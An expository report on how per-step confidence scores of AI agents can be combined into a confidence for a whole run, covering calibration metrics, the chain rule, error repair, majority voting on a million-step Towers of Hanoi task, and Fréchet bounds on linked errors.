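# Combining step confidences into confidence in a whole agent run: product, minimum and average

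## Runs, steps and where confidence scores come from

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, a file edit, a click or a payment. The program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Each choice depends on earlier results, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the final answer may not reveal it. Developers therefore attach confidence scores to an agent's work. These are estimates, between 0 and 1, of how likely the work is to be right, and people use them to decide what to accept and what to send to a human reviewer.

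Research on such scores first focused on single questions with single answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on the subject and found almost none from before 2024 about agents. An agent that takes ten steps can have ten scores, but the person who has to accept or reject its work needs one, so the ten have to be combined.

### A run, step by step

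ALFWorld is a simulated household that agents operate through text commands. One of its tasks is "examine a bowl with the desklamp". *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an agent that solved this task in ten actions, with the confidence the agent stated for each action.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to desk 1 | 0.90 |
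| 2 | look | 0.90 |
| 3 | examine desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | go to shelf 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 | examine shelf 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | go to dresser 1 | 0.85 |
| 7 | go to desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 8 | take bowl 1 from desk 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | go to dresser 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | use desklamp 1 | 0.90 |

A *run* is the whole sequence from the task to its end. Many papers call it a trajectory. It contains the agent's actions and the observations they return, such as that an alarm clock, a bowl and a mug are on the desk. A *step* is one action together with its observation. A *prefix* is the part of a run completed so far. After step 3 of the bowl run, the prefix contains three actions at the desk and the observations that a bowl is there and a lamp is not.

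In the notation of Lin and colleagues, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation that follows, and $h_t$ is the history, or prefix, up to and including step $t$. The *step confidence* $c_t = c(a_t, h_{t-1})$ is a number for the action given everything before it. *Run confidence* is one number for the whole run or for a prefix. A developer can compute it from the step confidences or estimate it directly. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that starts with the claim that the agent accomplished its task, breaks it into smaller claims that evidence in the run can support or undermine, scores those claims, and combines their scores instead of step confidences.

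Run confidence is an estimate of *run reliability*, $R$, the true probability that the run succeeds. We can't observe $R$ for a single run. We observe only the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The agent in the table was told to reconsider any action for which its stated confidence fell below a threshold. At step 4 it proposed looking around again, with confidence 0.80, then reconsidered and went to the shelf instead. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to an agent without this instruction, and it never left the desk. It picked up the bowl and put it back six times before it reached the limit of 50 steps. Its stated confidence averaged 0.80, never fell below 0.65 and was 0.85 on the last step. Most of those actions look sensible individually, so a run can have fairly high step scores and still make no progress.

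In the successful run, the agent also made a detour to the shelves and did not find the lamp there. Whether that detour counts as a wrong step or as ordinary searching depends on how we define a wrong step, and this definition affects how we can use the numbers afterwards.

### Three sources of a step confidence

The simplest way to get a step confidence is to ask the agent for it. In the bowl experiment, the agent was prompted to follow every action with a number from 0.0 to 1.0 and an explanation of its doubts. This takes little extra computation and works with any model that follows instructions, including commercial models that return only text.

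Models tend to state too much confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes that span several files. The same models then reviewed the finished patches and estimated the chance that each was correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 77%. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% and estimated 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and estimated 61%. These estimates are for whole tasks, but models are asked for confidence in single steps the same way.

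The size of the error also depends on the agent's tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes overconfidence worse while a code interpreter reduces it. Its explanation is that search returns noisy material, whereas running code gives definite feedback. If that holds generally, a confidence of 0.9 after a search is less reliable than 0.9 after a passing test, even within one run.

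Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible token before it picks one. Averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities over an action, then exponentiating the result, gives a score between 0 and 1. An action of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 gets 0.88. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used such averages as baselines, either over the last step or over the whole run.

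Such a number measures how predictable the wording was, not how likely the answer is to be correct. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" gives each a middling score, although they are the same answer. Conversely, a false sentence can consist almost entirely of words that were easy to predict, and over a long stretch of reasoning those words outweigh the one that mattered. Most of the strongest models are also available only through interfaces that do not reveal token probabilities, which Zhang, Choubey and colleagues gave as a reason for relying on stated confidence.

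Developers can also train a separate model to produce the scores. The best-known kind is the process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution, typically in mathematics. Other scorers use the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) built one that predicts success from the activations at the moments when the agent chooses an action. On tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, it did better than baselines that use only the generated text and its probabilities. This method requires access to the model's activations, which the makers of closed models do not provide.

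A trained scorer's outputs may not be accurate probabilities. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes process reward models as often poorly calibrated and likely to overestimate the chance of success. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) attributes part of this overestimation to scoring a partial solution without regard to which model will finish it, which makes the score too high when a weak model has to do the rest. In that paper, correcting the scores against measured success rates brought the average error close to zero, and one scorer, ReasonEval, needed less correction than the others.

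### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score for a step or a whole run can be good in two separate ways. It is *calibrated* if a share $p$ of the cases with confidence $p$ turn out correct, so that $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$. It *ranks* well if successful cases tend to have higher scores than failed ones.

An example with twenty imaginary runs shows how researchers measure both. Ten runs have a run confidence of 0.9, and seven of those succeed. The other ten have a run confidence of 0.6, and five of those succeed.

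*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the runs into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of successes in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share of successes}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of runs in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of runs. The bins have gaps of 0.2 and 0.1 and equal weight, so the ECE is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0. The ECE depends on the bin borders, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of borders can change which of two methods scores better.

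The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each run's confidence score and its outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is calculated without bins, and lower is better. A run with confidence 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so confident mistakes raise the Brier score sharply. The Brier score for the twenty runs is 0.255.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means every successful run scores higher than every failed one. The twenty runs contain 12 successes and 8 failures, which makes 96 pairs of one success and one failure. The successful run has the higher score in 35 pairs,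 and 46 are ties, so the AUROC is (35 + 23)/96, or 0.60.

Two changes to the scores show the difference. The first replaces each score with the success rate of its group, so 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.6 becomes 0.5. The second gives every run the overall success rate, 0.6.

| Scores for the same twenty runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
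| Corrected: 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| Constant: 0.6 for every run | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because it changes the values of the scores and keeps their order. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell runs apart. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate runs. The constant gets a better Brier score than the original scores, even though only the original scores carry information about which runs fail.

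Real agents show the same pattern. When Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC of those estimates on 100 tasks was 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70), which is not clearly better than guessing. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* also mentions a baseline that looks well calibrated but separates success from failure at close to chance. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful.

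In the experiments of Zhang, Xiong and Wu, neither stated confidence nor the token probabilities of the last step were consistently better on these measures. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.121 and the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.101. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.614, while the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.686 and an AUROC of 0.604. On these hard questions, both were off from the actual success rate by about two thirds of the scale.

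Whether a score needs to rank runs well or be calibrated depends on how it is used. A team that has time to review ten runs a day needs only a good ranking to find the ten most doubtful ones. If the team instead accepts every run scoring above 0.95 without review, the scores must be calibrated at least above that threshold, because the team is relying on their actual values.

### Run A

*Run A* is an invented example of a finished run with ten steps. Step 4 has a confidence of 0.60, and the other nine steps have 0.97. Four simple rules can combine these scores into one: take the minimum, the mean, the last step's score or the product. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues used the first three to evaluate their household and shopping agents, and they used the product in deriving the chance that a run is still free of critical errors. The last column applies the same rules to the bowl run.

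| Rule | Run confidence is | Run A | Bowl run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | all step confidences multiplied together | 0.456 | 0.28 |
| Minimum, or weakest link | the lowest step confidence | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean | the arithmetic average of the step confidences | 0.933 | 0.88 |
| Last step | the confidence of the final step alone | 0.97 | 0.90 |

For run A the product is $0.97^9 \times 0.60 = 0.456$ and the mean is $(9 \times 0.97 + 0.60)/10 = 0.933$. Depending on how the same ten scores are combined, the run appears either slightly less likely than not to be right or very likely to be right. With a threshold of 0.90 for accepting work without review, run A would pass on the mean or the last step's score, but not on the product or the minimum.

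A single outcome cannot show which rule is right. The bowl run succeeded, but runs with a 28% chance of success succeed about 28 times in 100, so the 0.28 in its column could still be correct. The rest of this report is about which of the four numbers for run A, if any, is the chance that the run succeeded.

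## How the chance that a run is still valid falls step by step

Combining step confidences into a run confidence requires defining when a single action counts as correct. Lin and colleagues compare two definitions, and the choice between them determines whether multiplying the step results gives the run's chance of success.

### Two definitions of a correct step

$Y_t$ is 1 if step $t$ was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Under the *local-goal* definition, a step is correct if it achieved its immediate purpose, such as finding a page or getting edited code to compile. Someone reading the log can usually judge this as soon as the observation comes back. Under the *survival* definition, a step is correct if the task can still succeed from the prefix that ends with that step.

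In the bowl run, steps 4 and 5, the detour to the shelves, missed their local goal. They were still correct in the survival sense, because the agent had plenty of steps left to reach the dresser, where the lamp was. The run succeeded, so $Y = 1$, but the product of the local-goal labels is 0. The opposite can also happen. If an agent makes ten edits that all compile but the final program does the wrong thing, the product is 1 and $Y = 0$.

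The product of a run's survival labels always equals its outcome, because once success is out of reach it stays out of reach, and after the last step "success is still possible" means that the run succeeded. However, nobody can determine these labels from a log, since that would require knowing every way the run could have continued. A developer can approximate them by restarting the agent many times from the same prefix and counting successes. This requires a resettable environment, and it measures how often this agent succeeds from that prefix rather than whether success is possible. Twenty failures in twenty restarts are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

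Survival labels can also be uninformative. The agent that never left the desk could have finished its task at almost any time before the 50-step limit, because with the bowl in hand it needed only two more actions. Nearly all of its wasted steps would therefore be labelled "correct", and the first "wrong" step would be the one that left too few steps to finish.

The definition also determines where an error appears in the data. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, meaning the earliest step at which the run departed from a sound state in a way that led to the failure. For 88 of the runs, human annotators had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two steps coincided in only 40 runs. In 37 runs the origin came earlier, by a median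 of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. In 11 runs it came later. The study reports no check of whether people would identify the same origins, so the exact counts may change. Still, a scorer trained on origins would learn to expect errors at different steps than one trained on decisive steps.

Some failures don't happen in any step. In 25 of the 58 hand-built runs in the same public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Step confidences can't account for such a failure unless the developer adds a factor for how the run ends.

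### The chain rule

Assume absorbing failure, so that one wrong step makes the run fail for good. This is true by definition for survival labels, and it is a real assumption for local-goal labels. Let $R_t$ be the probability that the first $t$ steps are all correct, and let $q_t$ be the survival factor, the probability that step $t$ is correct given that every earlier step was correct:

$$q_t = \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

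The share of runs that are clean after two steps is the share that are clean after one, times the share of those that also get the second step right. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so $R_t = R_{t-1}\,q_t$, and for the whole run

$$R = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$$

The product formula is exact however the agent's errors depend on one another, because each factor describes only the runs with no errors so far. The common objection that errors are not independent applies instead to multiplying step accuracies, $p_t$, which average over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong.

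Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs get step 1 right. Step 2 is right in 855 of those 900 runs and in 40 of the 100 spoiled runs. The survival factor for step 2 is then $q_2 = 855/900 = 0.95$, and the step accuracy is $p_2 = 895/1000 = 0.895$. Multiplying the survival factors gives $0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, which is exactly the share of runs with both steps correct. Multiplying the step accuracies gives $0.90 \times 0.895$, or about 0.806. The step accuracies alone are enough to bound $R$ but not to calculate it.

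Survival labels make this mistake worse. With these labels, a run that has gone wrong gets a 0 at every later step, so $p_t$ equals $R_t$. With three steps and survival factors of 0.95, the step accuracies are 0.95, 0.903 and 0.857. The last is already the chance that the whole run is valid, but multiplying all three gives 0.735.

The hazard, $\lambda_t$, is one minus the survival factor. If the hazard is the same at every step, $R = (1-\lambda)^T$, so a hazard of 3% brings reliability below one half after 23 steps. Hazards late in a run are hard to measure because only runs that are still clean can be used to estimate them. Lin and colleagues note that a sample of $N$ runs leaves only about $N R_{t-1}$ for estimating the hazard at step $t$. With 1,000 runs and a constant hazard of 0.05, about 81 runs are still clean at the start of step 50. The standard error of the estimated hazard is then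 0.024, roughly half the hazard itself, compared with 0.007 at step 1.

### Run A and its doubtful step

If the confidences in run A are accurate survival factors, the chance that the run is still valid falls as follows.

| After step | Survival factor of that step | Chance that the run is still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.548 |
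| 5 | 0.97 | 0.531 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.515 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.485 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.470 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.456 |

Even if the other nine steps were perfect, step 4 would limit the chance that the whole run is valid to 0.60, because no factor in the product can exceed 1. The six confident steps after step 4 don't offset the doubt about it. Each of their confidences is the chance that a step is right if the earlier steps are right, and gives no evidence that they are.

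Many small risks can lower $R$ as much as one large risk. Seventeen steps at 0.97 multiply to 0.596, slightly below the single step at 0.60. The lowest survival factor is therefore only an upper bound on $R$, and $R$ can be far below it in a run with many steps.

The position of the doubtful step doesn't change the final product, but it does affect how much work is at risk. In run A the doubtful step is step 4, so there is a 45% chance that steps 5 to 10 build on an error. If it were step 10, no later steps would depend on it. This is a reason to check run A immediately after step 4.

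### When later observations raise the estimate

Zhang and colleagues, whose agent produced the bowl run, derive a similar calculation in the appendix to *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. They let $V_t = 1$ if the run up to step $t$ contains no critical error, and they update the probability of this with the recursion

$$P(V_t = 1 \mid h_t) = c_t \cdot P(V_{t-1} = 1 \mid h_{t-1})$$

where $c_t$ is the confidence that the current action is correct. They conclude that validity can never rise during a run, and they take this as the mathematical form of what they call the "Spiral of Hallucination", in which one early mistake permanently invalidates everything after it.

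The conclusion holds for a forecast. A run that is valid through step 10 must have been valid through step 4, so from any fixed state of knowledge the chance of being valid through step 10 can't be the higher of the two. But an agent's knowledge is not fixed. The left side of the recursion uses $h_t$, which includes the latest information, while the belief about earlier steps on the right uses only $h_{t-1}$. Conditioning both factors on the same history gives the exact form:

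$$P(V_t = 1 \mid h_t) = P(V_t = 1 \mid V_{t-1} = 1, h_t)\cdot P(V_{t-1} = 1 \mid h_t)$$

The last factor is the belief about the earlier steps after seeing the new observation, and it can be higher than it was before.

Suppose that after step 4 of run A the agent runs a test that leaves the work unchanged. Of valid prefixes, 95% pass the test, and of invalid ones, 20% pass. Before the test, the chance that the run is valid is 0.548. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives

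$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.548}{0.95 \times 0.548 + 0.20 \times 0.452} = 0.85$$

The estimate is now above 0.60, which seemed to be the upper limit after step 4. With six more steps at 0.97, the forecast for the end of the run is 0.71 instead of 0.456. If the test fails instead, the chance that the run is valid drops to 0.07.

The test passes 61% of the time, and averaging the confidence after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how often each happens, gives 0.548 again. So we can't expect a test to raise confidence before we know its result. Validity falls on average, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it need not fall in every run. A score that only multiplies step confidences can never go up, so it can't reflect passing tests or any other evidence that an earlier doubtful step turned out well.

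Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs, an observation or message contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, and in 41 no agent mentioned it. A separate scorer could have used it to lower the run confidence. The study can't show how far to lower it, because Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often successful runs contain apparent contradictions, and the study includes only failed runs.

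An agent's stated confidence may also be the wrong quantity to put into the recursion. The factor $c_t$ has to be the chance that step $t$ is correct if the earlier steps were. Zhang and colleagues keep earlier confidences and doubts in the agent's context so that its current confidence reflects the accumulated risk. To the extent that this works, the latest confidence already includes the doubt about step 4, and multiplying it by the earlier scores counts that doubt twice. A developer therefore has to know what the agent was asked before deciding whether to multiply.

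Zhang and colleagues also offer the lowest step confidence as a "conservative" substitute for the product. But the product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest of them, so the minimum is the less conservative estimate.

### When agents repair their errors

Agents can retry a failed call, reopen the right page or undo an edit. This doesn't affect the calculation under the survival definition, because an error the agent could undo never made success impossible. But under the local-goal definition, it breaks the assumption of absorbing failure. The product of the survival factors is then the chance of a run without any error, and the chance of success can be much higher.

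A simple model has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and a run that is off track returns with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the chance of being on track after step $t$, then

$$x_t = (1-e)\,x_{t-1} + r\,(1 - x_{t-1})$$

The chance that a run is on track settles at $r/(e+r)$, where runs go off track as often as they are repaired. With an error rate $e$ of 0.05 and a repair rate $r$ of 0.20, this is 0.80.

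| Steps | Without repair | With repair rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Repair also reduces the effect of an early low-confidence step on the final result. If run A has the same repair rate, its chance of being on track drops to 0.57 at step 4 and then rises to 0.81 by step 10. Making step 4 perfect would raise the final figure by only 0.08, compared with 0.30 under absorbing failure, where errors are never repaired.

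Whether real agents behave this way depends on how often they repair errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them. Without outside help, agents on computer-use tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, recovered from 54.8% of their errors, and an agent on web tasks recovered from 32.8%. The median recovery took two steps on computer-use tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps.

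A constant repair rate of 0.20 fits the speed of these recoveries reasonably well, since it would remove half of all errors in about three steps. It does not fit the large share of errors that remained to the end, because under the two-state model almost every error disappears if the run lasts long enough. Agents seem to fix some errors quickly and others not at all.

Repair can also be much rarer. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. It corrected all the errors in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any. The judge was another language model.

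Adding a third state, permanent failure, gives a rough idea of what these rates would mean for a longer run. The table uses an assumed error rate of 0.05 per step and counts every unrepaired error as a permanent failure.

| Share of errors that agents repair | Source of the share | No permanent error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Absorbing failure | 0.36 |
| 18.7% | *ReflectPO*, small model | 0.44 |
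| 32.8% | Duan and colleagues, web tasks | 0.50 |
| 54.8% | Duan and colleagues, computer-use tasks | 0.63 |

These figures are all well below the two-state model's 0.80, and they keep falling as the run gets longer. Permanent errors accumulate as they do under absorbing failure, but more slowly.

Even these figures are only loosely related to success. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every recorded error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. So a run can still fail after every recorded error is repaired, and an unrepaired error doesn't always prevent success. The gap between 60.0% and 20.6% may reflect easier tasks as well as the benefit of recovery, since the study did not control which runs recovered.

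The evidence does not support inferring a model's repair rate from its accuracy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate and can get worse. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. A strong model's few remaining errors may be harder to fix. Among computer-use agents, which see the screen after each action, the newer model did better. On shared tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

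The repair rate $r$ also varies by action within one run. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. For the email, $r$ is close to zero whatever the agent's average repair rate, so the calculation for absorbing failure applies.

### Where better steps pay most

Under absorbing failure, the chain rule also shows which step to improve. Differentiating $R$ with respect to one survival factor leaves the product of all the others:

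$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial q_t} = \frac{R}{q_t}$$

A fixed gain in accuracy therefore helps most at the step with the lowest survival factor. In run A, the derivative is 0.76 for step 4 and 0.47 for every other step. Raising step 4 from 0.60 to 0.63 adds 0.023 to the run's reliability, while raising any other step from 0.97 to 1.00 adds 0.014.

The difference is larger if a check removes a fixed share of errors instead of adding a fixed amount of accuracy. Halving the hazard at step 4 raises $R$ from 0.456 to 0.608, while halving the hazards at all nine other steps raises it only to 0.524. If each check takes the same effort, the developer should add the first one at step 4.

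In a very long run with similar steps, fixing any single step barely changes the chance of success. To complete a million steps with a probability of 0.95, an agent that can't repair errors needs an average hazard of about 5 in 100 million per step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried to reach such a low error rate by checking every step in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

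Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models had reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues made separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini for each move instead of asking one model for the whole solution. Every call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which then went into the following call.

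This design makes the survival factors unusually easy to measure. The strategy fixes the correct position at every point, so the researchers could give the model correct positions from anywhere in the puzzle and count its wrong replies, without needing error-free runs of hundreds of thousands of moves. The error rate also hardly changed as they added disks.

For each move, the program sampled replies until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance that the correct answer wins is

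$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The researchers describe error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 for replies of normal length. With $p = 0.999$, the formula gives these results for the full puzzle.

| Votes ahead, $k$ | Hazard per move | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0.001 | about $10^{-456}$ |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.999 |

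Each extra vote of margin divides the hazard by about a thousand, so the required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three. They also discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs of confused reasoning. In their data, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

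The program made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This single run shows that an error-free run is possible, but not how often one would occur. The estimate of a high success rate is based on the formula and the measured error rate of single moves.

Checking less often would have cost far more. If each call produced several moves, a vote would count only when the whole sequence matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the expected cost grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves.

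This was possible because the prompt supplied the strategy, each move had one correct answer that the program could compare exactly, and a short description of the position contained everything the next call needed. Most agent tasks lack these features. In a research or programming task, a developer often doesn't know how to divide the work into steps like these, and two good replies may look quite different.

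The voting formula also assumes that errors in replies to the same prompt are independent. A preliminary test supported this assumption. The researchers ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. But on the full puzzle, when they kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding suspect replies reduced the number of such moves.

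Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong replies the model read one of the lists backwards. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and placed disk 13 on it. The correct answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing as more samples were drawn. If the misreading had been more common than the correct answer, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

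## What step confidences leave open when errors are linked

A run's reliability is the product of its survival factors. A developer often has only step accuracies, which don't show whether errors at different steps occur in the same runs. If an agent gets each of two steps wrong in 10% of its runs, it will fail in 10% of runs if the two errors always occur together and in 20% if they never do.

### The range that step accuracies allow

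Suppose an agent has made 1,000 runs of ten steps each, and run A's ten numbers are step accuracies instead of survival factors. Step 4 was then wrong in 400 runs, and each of the other nine steps was wrong in 30. A run still fails if any step is wrong.

In the worst case, no run contains more than one error. The errors then spoil 400 + 9 × 30 = 670 runs, and 330 succeed. This is the minimum because each of the 670 errors can spoil at most one run. In the best case, the errors overlap as much as possible, so the same 30 runs go wrong at all nine of the other steps and also at step 4. Then 600 runs succeed, and no more can, because the 400 runs with a wrong step 4 fail whatever happens elsewhere.

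The same reasoning works for any step accuracies $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\Bigr) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min_t\, p_t$$

These limits, called the Fréchet bounds, hold however the errors depend on one another. For run A they are 0.33 and 0.60. The product, 0.456, is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that the outcomes of some steps give no information about the others.

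| Step accuracies | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.33 | 0.456 | 0.60 |
| Bowl run | 0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Ten steps at 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |

In the last row the product is almost equal to the lower bound. When errors are rare and independent, two seldom occur in the same run, so independence is close to the worst case. Linked errors could make the run's reliability much higher than the product, but only slightly lower. For the bowl run and the steps at 0.90, the error rates add up to 1 or more, so the lower bound is zero and the range is too wide to be much use.

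The lower bound also works as an error budget. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are linked can still ensure that at least 95% of ten-step runs succeed by keeping the ten error rates to a total of 5%, or 0.5% per step.

Knowing only whether errors are positively or negatively correlated narrows the range. For two positively correlated events, *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025), a paper on a logic programming language, puts the probability that both occur between the product and the minimum of their probabilities. If errors in run A are positively correlated at every step, its reliability is between 0.456 and 0.60.

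### Why the minimum is not a cautious estimate

The minimum rule returns the upper bound, so as a probability it is correct only in the most favourable case, in which errors coincide as far as their frequencies allow. The cautious choice would be the lower bound, which is 0.33 for run A, so "conservative", Zhang and colleagues' word for the minimum, doesn't fit.

They base the minimum on a "weakest link" principle, by which a run is only as reliable as its most uncertain step. This is true of a real chain because the same load pulls on every link, so the weakest one breaks first and the strength of the others makes no difference. But an agent's steps can each fail for different reasons. Run A can get through step 4 and still fail at step 7, and the minimum leaves out that risk.

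Of the minimum, the mean and the last step's confidence, the minimum is the most cautious, since neither of the others can be lower than the lowest score. But it still doesn't account for the other nine steps.

Researchers met the same problem decades ago in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules written by specialists. A rule with several uncertain conditions needs a probability that all of them hold, and many systems, including the medical program Mycin, used the lowest of the conditions' probabilities. This minimum rule comes from fuzzy logic. Wise and Henrion showed in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (1986) that it is equivalent to ordinary probability with the maximum possible correlation between the conditions, so it gives the highest joint probability that the individual probabilities allow.

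*Uncertainty Management for Fuzzy Decision Support Systems*, an expert-systems paper posted online in 2013, calls the minimum the "best case". Its author found it surprising that most expert systems assumed maximum correlation. The paper's system, PICASSO, lets the programmer assign a correlation to each rule and assumes independence by default. An agent developer could do something similar, but would first need to know how correlation between steps affects the result.

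### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues prove with a two-step example (their Proposition 1) that calibrated step confidences need not multiply to a calibrated run confidence. Someone tosses a fair coin before the run, and both steps succeed if it lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a scorer that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the run succeeds with probability 0.5.

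In the second version, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. The scorer is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. An agent could face the first version if both steps need the same website, which is either up or down. It could face the second if both steps need the same single-use code, so only one of them can succeed.

The survival factors distinguish the two versions. Both have $q_1 = 0.5$. In the first, every run that gets step 1 right also gets step 2 right, so $q_2 = 1$ and $R = 0.5$. In the second, no run that gets step 1 right gets step 2 right, so $q_2 = 0$ and $R = 0$.

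The second version depends on the local-goal definition of a correct step. Under the survival definition, step 1 is never correct in that version, because its success rules out success at step 2, so a confidence of 0.5 for step 1 would be badly calibrated. Lin and colleagues point out that the survival definition removes the contradiction only by requiring the scorer to foresee how the run will continue.

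For two steps, they give the effect of any amount of dependence:

$$\Pr(\text{both steps right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two outcomes. It is positive if the two steps tend to be right or wrong together, negative if one tends to be right when the other is wrong, and zero if they are independent. The standard deviation of the outcome at step $t$ is $\sigma_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$. In the coin example, $\rho$ is 1 in the first version, so the formula adds 0.25, and −1 in the second, so it subtracts 0.25.

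Most pairs of steps can't reach either extreme. In run A, steps 3 and 4 have accuracies of 0.97 and 0.60. Their product is 0.582, and the Fréchet bounds are 0.57 and 0.60. Putting these bounds into the formula limits $\rho$ to between −0.14 and 0.22. A correlation of 1 would require equal accuracies, and step 4 is wrong far more often than step 3. A correlation of 0.2, usually considered weak, is therefore close to the maximum for these two steps.

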